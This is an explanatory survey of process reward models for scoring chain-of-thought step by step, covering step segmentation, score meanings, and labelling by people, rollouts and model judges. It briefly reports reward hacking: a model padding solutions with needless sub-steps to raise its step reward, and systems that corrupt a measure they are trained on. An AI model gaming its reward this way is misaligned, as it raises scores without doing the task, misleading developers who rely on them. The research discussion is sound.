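# Scoring chain-of-thought explanations step by step for reward modelling

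## What it means to score an explanation in parts

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. This chain of thought serves as the model's explanation of how it reached the answer. Process reward modelling splits the explanation into steps, scores each step, and combines the scores into an overall score. Developers use the overall score to choose the best of several explanations or to train the model to write better ones. Most of the research deals with mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and a careful reader can check the steps.

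Suppose a school has 4 classrooms, each classroom has 6 tables, and each table seats 5 pupils. How many pupils can sit down? A model might write "4 × 6 = 24 tables" on one line and "24 × 5 = 120 pupils" on the next. This explanation has two steps, and the last one contains the final answer. A prefix is the question plus all the steps up to a given point.

A reward model is a separate model, usually a language model with some further training, that takes an explanation as input and outputs a number. In best-of-N selection, the first model writes N explanations of the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This process doesn't change the first model. Suppose three of four attempts at the seating problem end in 120 and the fourth ends in 130 because it contains the error 4 × 6 = 26. A useful reward model gives the fourth attempt the lowest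 score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the explanations. The scores serve as rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that explanations like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A flaw in the scoring does more harm here than in selection, because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates. Raising the score without doing the task any better is called reward hacking.

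### One score or several

An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, and its training data usually record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) has a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation makes a PRM a function from a text $y$ to a list of pairs,

$$f(y) = \big((y_1, r_1), (y_2, r_2), \dots, (y_n, r_n)\big),$$

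where the $y_i$ are consecutive pieces of the text and $r_i$ is the reward for piece $i$. An outcome reward model is then the case $n = 1$. The definition leaves open where the cuts go and what the numbers mean, and a good deal of the difficulty sits in those two gaps.

An outcome reward model gives the attempt that ended in 130 a single low score. A PRM should give a low score to the step "4 × 6 = 26", which is more useful for repairing the solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for scoring steps. If the only training label for a ten-line solution is "wrong", the reward model has to infer which line caused the error, a problem known as credit assignment. On hard problems nearly every solution contains a mistake, so labelling another one "wrong" adds little information.

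They also expected step-level feedback to be easier for people to interpret. It need not add much work for the judge, who already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct when there is no easily checked final answer. Finally, they hoped that scoring the steps would encourage reasoning that people have endorsed, since scoring only the answer rewards any reasoning that happens to reach it.

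The hope that single steps are easy to judge looks the weakest. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that labelling every step multiplies the work, since solutions in two common test sets for these models average 7.1 and 13.4 steps. They also doubt that the steps stay easy to check, because on olympiad problems an ordinary annotator struggles to tell a subtle error from a correct but unfamiliar move, and may mark down valid reasoning they don't understand.

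### Where the idea came from

In April 2022, a few months before the first large experiment, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for judging the reasoning. Their post, *Supervise process, not outcomes*, was written for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. They said it contained almost no new ideas, and gave Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any it did contain.

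Part of their case is about tasks where outcomes are unavailable. Nobody can collect enough results from decades-long forecasts or policy decisions to train a system on them. But people trust some things they haven't seen succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules it used. The other part is about tasks where outcomes are available but a system can game them. If corrupting the measure is easier than doing the job, a capable enough system trained on the measure will eventually corrupt it.

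Stuhlmüller and Byun's remedy was to break a long task into "independently meaningful" short ones and to supervise those. They recognised that this is fragile, because the components soon stop making sense on their own once developers tune them all towards one overall metric. Independent meaning is also a more demanding requirement than it seems. In Ought's scheme, somebody designs each subtask to stand alone, but the steps a model writes when doing arithmetic haven't been designed that way.

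Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then ran the comparison at DeepMind on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version of their model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Another started from five worked examples and then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right final answer. At test time each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote decided the answer. The imitation-trained version got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the answer-trained version 23.5%. When an outcome reward model chose the answer instead, the error rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%. Using a process reward model trained on human step labels lowered the imitation-trained version's error rate only slightly further, to 14.1%. Step supervision therefore improved final-answer accuracy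 very little, and it required hundreds of tokens of human-written text per question, compared with between one and four for answer supervision.

Annotators checked the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was correct. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. These figures are noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to mark an error and 31.7% if one was enough. In one example, chosen to show faulty reasoning, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The answer-trained model reached the correct answer, 12, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

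The same experiments also found that the two sorts of reward model can behave alike. Uesato and colleagues had their outcome reward model predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to correct answers. They also warn that written reasoning need not match the computation inside the model, so a step score applies only to the text.

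Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, many more step labels and the harder MATH problems, and found that step supervision clearly outperformed answer supervision. They attributed the difference from the earlier result to scale. In their account, a small amount of step supervision does about as well as a large amount of answer supervision, and step supervision does better as more step labels are added.

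Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, later used reinforcement learning to train a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They rewarded it either for the final answer or for the share of its steps that matched the intermediate calculations in a reference solution. Step rewards gave 63.7% correct answers against 53.8% for answer rewards, a much bigger gap than Uesato and colleagues had found. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's explanations were logically well formed, against 40% for the answer-rewarded model. (The abstract reports better step validity for the step-rewarded model, but the paper's table shows the opposite.) Ten explanations against eighteen is thin evidence, and matching a reference number is a crude substitute for a person's approval, but the result is the opposite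 of what the hope about endorsed reasoning would predict.

### Three assumptions that tend to travel together

Scoring an explanation in parts can mean that a step can be scored without seeing the others, that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its steps, or that the best whole is made of the best steps. People conflate these claims, but they fail in different cases.

Start with scoring in isolation. A calculator can confirm "4 × 6 = 24" with no context at all. It will also confirm "26 × 5 = 130", which is correct arithmetic on a number that should never have been there. Is that step right or wrong? Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, hold that after an error the correctness of an individual later step is ill-defined, and they attach their labels to prefixes instead: a prefix either contains a mistake or it doesn't. The annotators for Uesato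 and colleagues had worked much the same way, marking the first major mistake, after which every remaining step counted as incorrect. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) goes further and drops the correctness of the step altogether. There the quality of step $t$ is

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t),$$

the chance of ending up right given the problem $x$ and everything written so far.

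All of these scorers read the prefix, but their training can still treat the steps as unrelated. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) criticizes most PRMs for treating each step's label as a separate classification problem and ignoring how the labels depend on one another.

Adding up step scores rewards length. If every correct step earns 1 point and every wrong step 0, the two-step solution of the seating problem earns 2, while a solution that spends nine lines restating the question and then multiplies wrongly earns 9. Averaging ranks the two correctly (1 against 0.9), but more padding can bring the wrong solution's average arbitrarily close to 1. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that learned to pad in this way, splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps when its reward was 40% step correctness and 60% overall verdict. Jia and colleagues instead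 start from the weakest-link rule, which gives a chain of reasoning the score of its worst step.

Sums can be respectable, though, even when the steps depend on one another. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the probability that every step in it is correct. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log \Pr(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t-1 \text{ correct}).$$

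This is an exact sum, but none of its terms requires a step to be judged alone, so additivity holds without isolation. The reverse can also happen, as when a calculator checks each line in isolation and a strict reader then rejects the whole solution for one bad line.

Combining the best steps from different solutions can produce a wrong answer. The seating problem has another good solution, which starts with "6 × 5 = 30 seats in each classroom" and then multiplies by the 4 classrooms to get 120. If we take the opening of the first solution, 24 tables, and continue with the second step of the other, multiplying by 4, we get 96, even though each step was correct in its own solution.

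A more sensible procedure chooses the best next step given what is already on the page, and repeats. That avoids the nonsense but can still go wrong. Suppose one opening has a 0.95 chance of being correct and its best continuation 0.60, while a rival opening has 0.90 and its best continuation 0.95. Choosing step by step takes the first opening and ends with 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, where the rival would have given 0.855. For a fixed number of steps, the identity

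$$\max_{s_1, \dots, s_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{s_t} r_t(s_t)$$

holds when each score depends on its own step alone and any step may follow any other. In other words, the claim about best steps is safe if isolation and additivity both hold and the steps also combine freely. Written reasoning rarely meets that last condition.

The trouble is easier to see outside mathematics. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of a program that must log in before it can post a comment on a web page. Going to the login page takes the program away from the page it needs to reach, so a scorer that measured distance to the target would mark down a necessary step. The damage seems small on grade-school mathematics. When Uesato and colleagues chose after every step rather than among finished solutions, final-answer error rose by 1–2%. They still used stepwise choice to generate training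 examples for one of their best models, which got 12.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for the version trained on whole-solution choices.

### The order of the work

Developers cut explanations into steps, often at line breaks. People or programs label the steps in a large collection of explanations, and the reward model trains on those labels. It then scores the steps of new explanations, and a rule such as a sum, a product or a minimum turns the scores into one number. Developers use that number to choose one explanation out of N or as a reward in training, although some training methods use the step scores directly. Zheng and colleagues depict the process as a loop, since the improved model writes the explanations for the next round of labelling. The choice of labels affects which rule makes sense later. Multiplying makes sense if each score means "this step is correct, given that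 the earlier ones are". If the scores mean "the final answer will be correct from here", each one already reflects all the earlier steps, so multiplying them counts the same early doubt again at every later step.

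## Cutting the explanation into steps and deciding what a step's score means

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, found that researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step and use four main ways of splitting a text into steps. The choice matters because each step gets one score. If a model writes both multiplications of the seating problem on one line, a scorer can only mark the line as a whole, and the score doesn't show which multiplication contains a mistake.

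### Where to cut

Most developers start a new step at each line break or at the end of each sentence. *PDCR* (2026), which deals with reasoning about images, calls this the most common heuristic. It takes little compute and works best when the text has a regular layout. To get a regular layout, Lightman and colleagues first showed their model a few solutions with one step per line, kept the model's own attempts that reached the right answer, and trained it on those for a single pass. They aimed to teach the layout without teaching new mathematics.

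Simple splitting rules work less well without such preparation. *TRACES* argues that sentences are too small a unit because a step in a mathematical argument often runs over several of them. Developers can ask the model to print a special marker between steps, but this uses extra tokens, and the instruction can cause mistakes because pretraining doesn't teach models to do this. They can also use a second model to split the text, but the steps then depend on that model's judgement.

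Another approach cuts the explanation where the model makes a decision. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that particular words seldom mark these places, so they cut where the model is unsure of the next word. In the seating problem, a model that has written "4 × 6" is almost certain to write "=" next, but it may have been undecided about whether to start with the tables or with the seats in each classroom. The researchers report that their reward model cost over 30% less to build than existing open-source ones and did better at best-of-N selection. According to *TRACES*, however, cuts based on uncertainty often separate equations that belong together, and they require access to the model's internals. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) cuts at particular words, but moves each cut to the start of the sentence and keeps a minimum distance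 between cuts, so that every piece is complete in meaning.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that accepts any run of consecutive tokens as a step. Luo and colleagues noticed that many of the cuts in Math-Shepherd, an earlier collection of automatically labelled solutions, weren't coherent, and they conjectured that a reward model doesn't need meaningful cuts. They aimed for 16 pieces per solution because most solutions in Math-Shepherd and in PRM800K, the 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, have fewer than 20 steps. Their procedure keeps halving a solution to locate the first error and stops when the remaining piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. The resulting pieces were about as long as those produced by splitting at line breaks.

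When votes among 64 solutions were weighted by their reward model's scores, 69.4% of 500 MATH problems were answered correctly, compared with 67.6% for a reward model trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for one trained on Math-Shepherd. The three training sets also differ in the number and source of their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts. It shows that a reward model can do well with arbitrary cuts, but not that they are as good as sensible ones.

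I suspect the choice of label explains much of the tolerance.

Luo and colleagues label a piece of an explanation by having a model continue from it repeatedly and counting how often the final answer is right. This success rate can be measured wherever the text is cut, even in the middle of a multiplication. But half a multiplication is neither correct nor incorrect, so anyone who wants to judge correctness needs pieces that each assert something.

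Splitting explanations into better steps can't fix a scoring scheme that fails for other reasons. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting explanations by sentence, line break and explicit step tag, with several ways of scoring the steps, on three model sizes and two datasets. None gave a useful training signal.

### Cutting down to single claims

Fact-checkers often cut more finely than this, breaking a passage into single claims, looking up evidence for each, and combining the results into a verdict. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, measured how much the cut affects that verdict, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. A method that produced an average of 22.92 claims per text scored 65.51, one that produced 1.66 scored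 65.91, and their own, which produced 8.14, scored 71.75. The number of claims doesn't fully explain the differences, since another method scored 69.76 with 8.33 claims, and the coarsest method also used a different checking model.

Cutting a text finely hurts results partly because each extra claim gives the checker another chance to reject a true text. In the tests on sentences and short passages, a text counts as supported only if every claim in it passes. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, a true text passes 92% of the time when cut into 4 claims and 70% of the time when cut into 18. On one set of ChatGPT passages, the finest method averaged 17.55 claims and scored 64.33, while the method of Magomere and colleagues averaged 4.26 and scored 78.55. Some of the extra claims were also worthless, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

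Coarse cuts cause a different problem, because a false detail can go unnoticed among true ones. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the coarsest method correctly classified 93.69% of supported answers but only 8.02% of unsupported ones.

A claim can also lose the context needed to check it, such as who won what in "he won it twice". Before splitting a sentence, Magomere and colleagues have their model rewrite it to stand alone, using the two sentences on either side. In mathematics, "so there are 120" has the same problem, but a scorer that reads the whole prefix can recover what the line refers to, so missing context matters mostly when steps are scored in isolation. Magomere and colleagues' tests also left out claims that rest on several connected facts, and a chain of reasoning consists largely of such claims.

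### Four things a score can mean

Once the pieces exist, developers have to decide what the number attached to each one stands for. Four meanings are in use:

- **Validity**: the step follows from what precedes it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, who built a reward model for law, biology and other subjects as well as mathematics, define their step scores roughly this way.
- **Clean prefix**: the text contains no error up to and including this step.
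- **Chance of success**: the probability $q_t$ of a right final answer.
- **Progress**: the amount by which the step raises that probability, for instance $q_t - q_{t-1}$.

Consider a wrong solution to the seating problem. The probabilities below are invented, and the chance of success before the first step is 0.90.

| Step | Validity | Clean prefix | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
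| "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each." | yes | yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| "4 × 6 = 26, so there are 26 tables." | no | no | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| "26 × 5 = 130, so 130 pupils can sit down." | yes | no | 0 | −0.20 |

The last step is valid if we accept that there are 26 tables, but it fails under every other meaning of the score. The opening step passes under the first three meanings but gets no credit for progress, because it only repeats the question.

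The middle step is false, yet it keeps a 0.20 chance of success because the model sometimes corrects the error later. The same false step would score higher with a model that is better at correcting errors. This is why the labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* asks whether a step is correct even when the continuation reaches the right answer. Conversely, on hard problems, a flawless opening can have a near-zero chance of success because the model can't complete the solution.

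So the chance of success depends on both the text and the model that will continue it. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method writes many solutions in parallel, dropping weak partial solutions and copying promising ones. Scores for step correctness didn't help it choose, which they attribute to the scores ignoring how likely the model was to finish. Estimates of the chance of success were more informative, though estimates based on a different model's continuations worked less well than estimates for the model writing the solutions.

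Progress comes in several versions too. Feng and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference, and their weight for a step is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}}.$$

A step that raises the chance of a right answer from 0.02 to 0.04 has a ratio of 2, and one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.52 has a ratio of 1.04, although the difference is the same. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the model's confidence in the right answer and gives a step credit only if it raises that confidence higher than it was after any earlier step. A correction that only restores the confidence lost to an error therefore gets no credit, though it would get a lot if steps were scored by the plain difference.

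### A formal definition of a correct step

Feng and colleagues complain that earlier work relied on an informal idea of step correctness, and they supply a definition. Every step, given the steps before it, is either correct or incorrect, and two axioms hold:

1. If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is correct.
2. If any step of a solution is incorrect, its final answer is incorrect.

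By the second axiom, a solution with the right answer contains only correct steps. A step is therefore correct if at least one correct solution begins with the prefix that ends in it. Feng and colleagues treat all other steps as incorrect, including every step that follows an incorrect one. In symbols, the score is

$$r(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) = \mathbb{1}\big[\sigma(x_{1:t}) > 0\big],$$

where $\sigma(x_{1:t})$ is the probability that a correct solution from the model begins with the steps $x_1, \dots, x_t$, and the score is 1 if that probability is above zero and 0 otherwise.

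This turns a chance of success into a yes or no, with a very low threshold for yes. The line "4 × 6 = 26" in the table has a 0.20 chance of success, so some correct solution begins with it, and the definition counts it as a correct step. The problem is the second axiom, which rules out a model making a mistake and then fixing it. It also rules out lucky solutions like the one about face masks. Luo and colleagues similarly treat a prefix as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, and they set such false positives aside.

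Alongside the proof, Feng and colleagues note that the labels of Lightman and colleagues could mark a step as correct even after an incorrect one, because a later step need not depend on every earlier step. This remark matters more in practice than the theorem. Suppose a solution says "4 × 6 = 26 tables", then "6 × 5 = 30 seats in each classroom", then "4 × 30 = 120". The second line uses only numbers from the question and the third builds on the second, so neither depends on the false first line. A scorer that tracks which steps depend on which could mark the later lines as correct, but one that only checks whether the steps so far contain an error could not.

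Feng and colleagues say that, in the ideal case, how such steps are labelled doesn't affect the score of the whole solution. This is true for the two rules they consider, the minimum and the product, because a single zero already makes either one zero. It isn't true for a sum, or for training that rewards each step separately.

### After the first error

Labellers often stop at the first mistake, which avoids the problem of how to label the steps after it. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to keep labelling cheap and partly to make their comparison with answer supervision fair. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision indicate that there are no mistakes. For an incorrect one, both indicate that a mistake exists, and step labels add only its location. Labelling later steps would have given step supervision more of an information advantage. Neither reason implies that those steps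 have no proper label.

Stopping there also suits ProcessBench, a standard test in which a model must name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as its answer, so the scores of later steps don't affect the result.

Training sets differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. Zeng and colleagues discard them. Of the 487,380 labelled steps in their collection, 47,163 are wrong, exactly one for each faulty explanation. A reward model trained on such data gets no labelled examples of steps that follow an error, so its scores for those steps are unreliable. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) keeps the later steps and marks them all as wrong, so a step is labelled correct only if every step before it is also correct.

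What a step's score means affects which scorer counts as good. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares several reward models on individual solutions and criticises one for giving high scores after a fatal error, whereas the scores from the paper's own model drop at the error and stay low. The criticism is fair if a score is meant to show that the solution has no errors so far, or how likely it is to succeed. But if a score measures only whether the step itself is valid, "26 × 5 = 130" should score high even after an error.

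Both discarding and blanket marking fail when models check their own work, as they commonly do in long chains of thought. If the model in the table had continued with "wait, 4 × 6 is 24", that line would deserve credit. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore marks a step after a mistake as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Neither rule covers a harmless restatement of the question. Jia and colleagues instead remove whatever the model has retracted and check whether any remaining statement is false or does not follow from the statements it rests on, so a corrected solution can count as free of errors.

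### Steps that are true but useless

A step can be true without advancing the solution, such as "There are 4 classrooms with 6 tables each." Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The neutral label let them decide later, when they used the scores, whether to count these steps as positive or negative.

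Zeng and colleagues have a language model label each step GOOD, OK or BAD. OK is for steps that are correct and easy to verify but redundant, such as a restatement or encouragement ("Good job!"), and for steps that make only a little progress. BAD covers true steps that are off-topic or too hard to verify, as well as false ones. The labelling model outputs only the position of the first BAD step, and every step before it receives the label 1, whether it was GOOD or OK. Under the instructions, a GOOD step can correct an earlier mistake, but if the labeller has marked that mistake BAD, the correction is discarded along with every other step after the mistake.

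The grades may still help the labelling model separate good steps from bad ones. When Zeng and colleagues removed the grade definitions and the reference answer from the instructions, the model's agreement with their own judgements fell from 83% to 7% on explanations originally labelled correct, and from 70% to 62% on those labelled incorrect. They removed both at once and checked explanations for only 30 questions, so we don't know how much of the drop came from removing the definitions.

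A progress score needs no middle grade, since a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets zero. The score can also differ from a labeller's judgement of which steps are useless. A labeller might see no use in restating the 4 classrooms and 6 tables, but the restatement gets a positive score if it makes the model less likely to get the multiplication wrong.

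## Getting step labels and training the scorer

A step scorer is usually a language model that reads the question and the solution and gives a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1 after each step. It reads from left to right, so the score of a step can depend on everything before it and on nothing after it. To train it, developers need a target $y_t$ for each score, and they most often use the cross-entropy loss,

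$$L = -\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\big].$$

When the target is 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. The targets can come from people, from a model that tries many times to finish the solution, or from a model acting as a judge. Some developers have no step targets and train only on final answers, which requires a different loss.

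### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K by having people label the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Their scorer predicts a single token after each step, and training maximises the log-probability of the token that matches the person's label. This is the same cross-entropy loss used to train language models, so ordinary training software can handle it.

Labels on solutions with obvious errors do little to improve the scorer. The researchers therefore showed the labellers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the best scorer so far. The scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers retrained the scorer several times while collecting labels and used each new version to pick the next batch of solutions.

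They couldn't afford to collect a second human dataset to measure how much this selection helped, so they used their large scorer in place of human labellers and trained smaller scorers on its labels. A small selector model ranked 1,000 solutions per problem. Convincing wrong answers made up 80% of each training set, and the most convincing of the remaining solutions made up the other 20%. The researchers estimate that a label on a selected solution was as useful as about 2.6 labels on random solutions. This estimate comes from a machine labeller and small models, so it may not carry over to people. The scorer trained on the most selected data fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because choosing 200 of 1,000 solutions leaves little variety. When they retrained the selector between rounds, training became unstable, and they couldn't work out why.

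In the main comparison, from 2023, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. The three methods were also tested on 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question. The process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

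However, the two reward models had different training data. The outcome model trained on 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many as PRM800K contains, and PRM800K leaned heavily towards wrong answers. For a fairer test, the researchers trained small scorers on identical solutions and changed only the supervision. Step labels from the large scorer worked best at every dataset size. The large scorer's verdicts on whole solutions came second, noticeably ahead of checking only the final answer, which approves solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. So answer supervision is weaker partly because some of its labels are wrong, and partly because it doesn't show where the error is.

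### Labels from repeated attempts to finish

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labeller with a second language model, the completer. It takes a prefix and writes $N$ different continuations, known as rollouts, each ending in a final answer. A program compares these answers with the known one and counts the matches, $K_t$. The count gives either a hard label or a soft one:

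$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K_t > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } K_t = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K_t}{N}.$$

Suppose the completer continues the faulty solution to the seating problem eight times from "4 × 6 = 26, so there are 26 tables", and two rollouts correct the error and end in 120. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is 1, which marks the false step as good in the training set.

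This can easily happen. If the chance of success after the false step is 0.20, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 83% of the time. The opposite error can also easily happen on a difficult problem. If a flawless opening has a 0.05 chance of success, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the hard label is then 0.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the labels are noisy but found them useful. They labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and trained on hard labels, partly because these fit the standard software. Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, their scorer got 44.5% of 500 MATH problems right, against 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. The gain was smaller with solutions from a DeepSeek model, where the scorer got 47.0%, the outcome reward model 45.3% and the majority vote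 45.4%.

The method needs a lot of computation. At 8 rollouts per step, a 16-step solution takes 128 rollouts. Luo and colleagues reduced this with a binary search for the first error. They start with a solution whose final answer is wrong and run rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first half. In their example, 25% of rollouts succeed after step 4, 50% after step 6 and none after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With $k$ rollouts per check, a solution of $M$ steps takes about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of $kM$, which reduces the 128 rollouts for 16 steps to about 32.

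The search works only if rollouts can succeed from any point before the first error and from none after it, which Luo and colleagues state as an assumption. A misleading check also does more damage than it would if every step had its own rollouts. If all eight rollouts from a sound midpoint fail, the search moves to the earlier half, which contains no error.

OmegaPRM, their full method, also keeps the rollouts it has paid for. It stores them in a tree in which solutions with the same opening share a branch, and any stored rollout with a wrong answer can become the next solution to search. A rollout of $\ell$ tokens from a prefix with success rate $c$ has the priority

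$$0.5^{\,1-c} \times 0.9^{\,\ell/500},$$

plus a bonus for prefixes that the search has seldom visited. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.76 if its prefix usually succeeds ($c = 0.75$) and 0.54 if it usually fails ($c = 0.25$). The formula favours mistakes that the model should have avoided, much as Lightman and colleagues favoured convincing ones.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step labelling produced 200,000, a 75-fold gain. Binary search alone cuts the work about fourfold for 16 steps, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Labels on branches of the same tree overlap substantially, so 75 times as many labels may not carry 75 times as much information. The researchers trained on a random tenth of the labels.

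### How rollout labels mislead

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of labels. The researchers, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had first trained a scorer on rollout labels in the usual way and been disappointed with it. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on rollout labels, on labels from a larger language model judging the same solutions, and on the human labels in PRM800K.

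The table gives their results on ProcessBench. F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the scorer finds the first error in a faulty solution, and how often it accepts a correct one. The last column gives the share of right answers when the scorer picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven other tests.

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, grade-school problems (GSM8K) | F1, olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
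|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels gave the best scorer on grade-school problems and the worst on olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained scorer passed only 54.4% of sound solutions, compared with 95.4% for the judge-trained scorer, and found the first error in only 12.1% of faulty solutions. This pattern is consistent with a weakness in the completer, which can finish nearly any sound solution to an easy problem but few to a hard one.

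Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing whether a step is correct with how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. A scorer trained on rollout labels learns to predict that likelihood, but ProcessBench tests whether the steps are correct.

The order reverses in the last column because best-of-8 selection counts only final answers. A strict scorer that marks down a lucky solution gets no credit for it and may lose a right answer. With human labels from PRM800K, the 7-billion-parameter scorer found the error in 38.2% of ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. With the Math-Shepherd labels it found 3.8%. The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and all three scorers did worse than a simple majority vote, at 66.2%. (The model that wrote these solutions answered 87.1% of MATH problems correctly by a vote of eight, so the 78.2% that took GPT-4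 1,860 attempts in 2023 is no longer a high score.)

To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This filter discarded about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, and the scorer trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter scorer, which used the same filter on a larger pool of solutions, reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the 56.5 of a scorer trained only on human labels.

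### Hard labels, soft labels and counts

The evidence conflicts on whether to use hard or soft labels. Luo and colleagues found that soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy in classifying steps, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for training on pairs of competing steps. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering their data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. They also tried raising the number of successful rollouts that a step needs to count as correct, and every increase made the scorer worse.

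The two teams didn't run the same experiment. Luo and colleagues used cross-entropy for both kinds of label, while Zhang and colleagues switched to squared error for the soft ones,

$$L = \sum_t (r_t - y_t)^2.$$

The filter also matters because it keeps the solutions for which a judge of correctness agrees with the rollouts. If the judge has approved a step, a soft label of 0.4 reflects only the difficulty of the problem. Someone who wants to predict success would still have reason to keep the 0.4.

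Soft labels are also imprecise. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the ratio from eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* proposes training on the count, $K$ successes in $N$ attempts, instead of the ratio. The scorer outputs a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is large when the scorer is sure of the mean. Together they define a Beta distribution over the chance of success, with parameters $a = \mu\kappa$ and $b = (1-\mu)\kappa$. The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count,

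$$L = -\log \left[ \binom{N}{K} \frac{B(K+a,\; N-K+b)}{B(a,\, b)} \right],$$

where $B$ is the Beta function.

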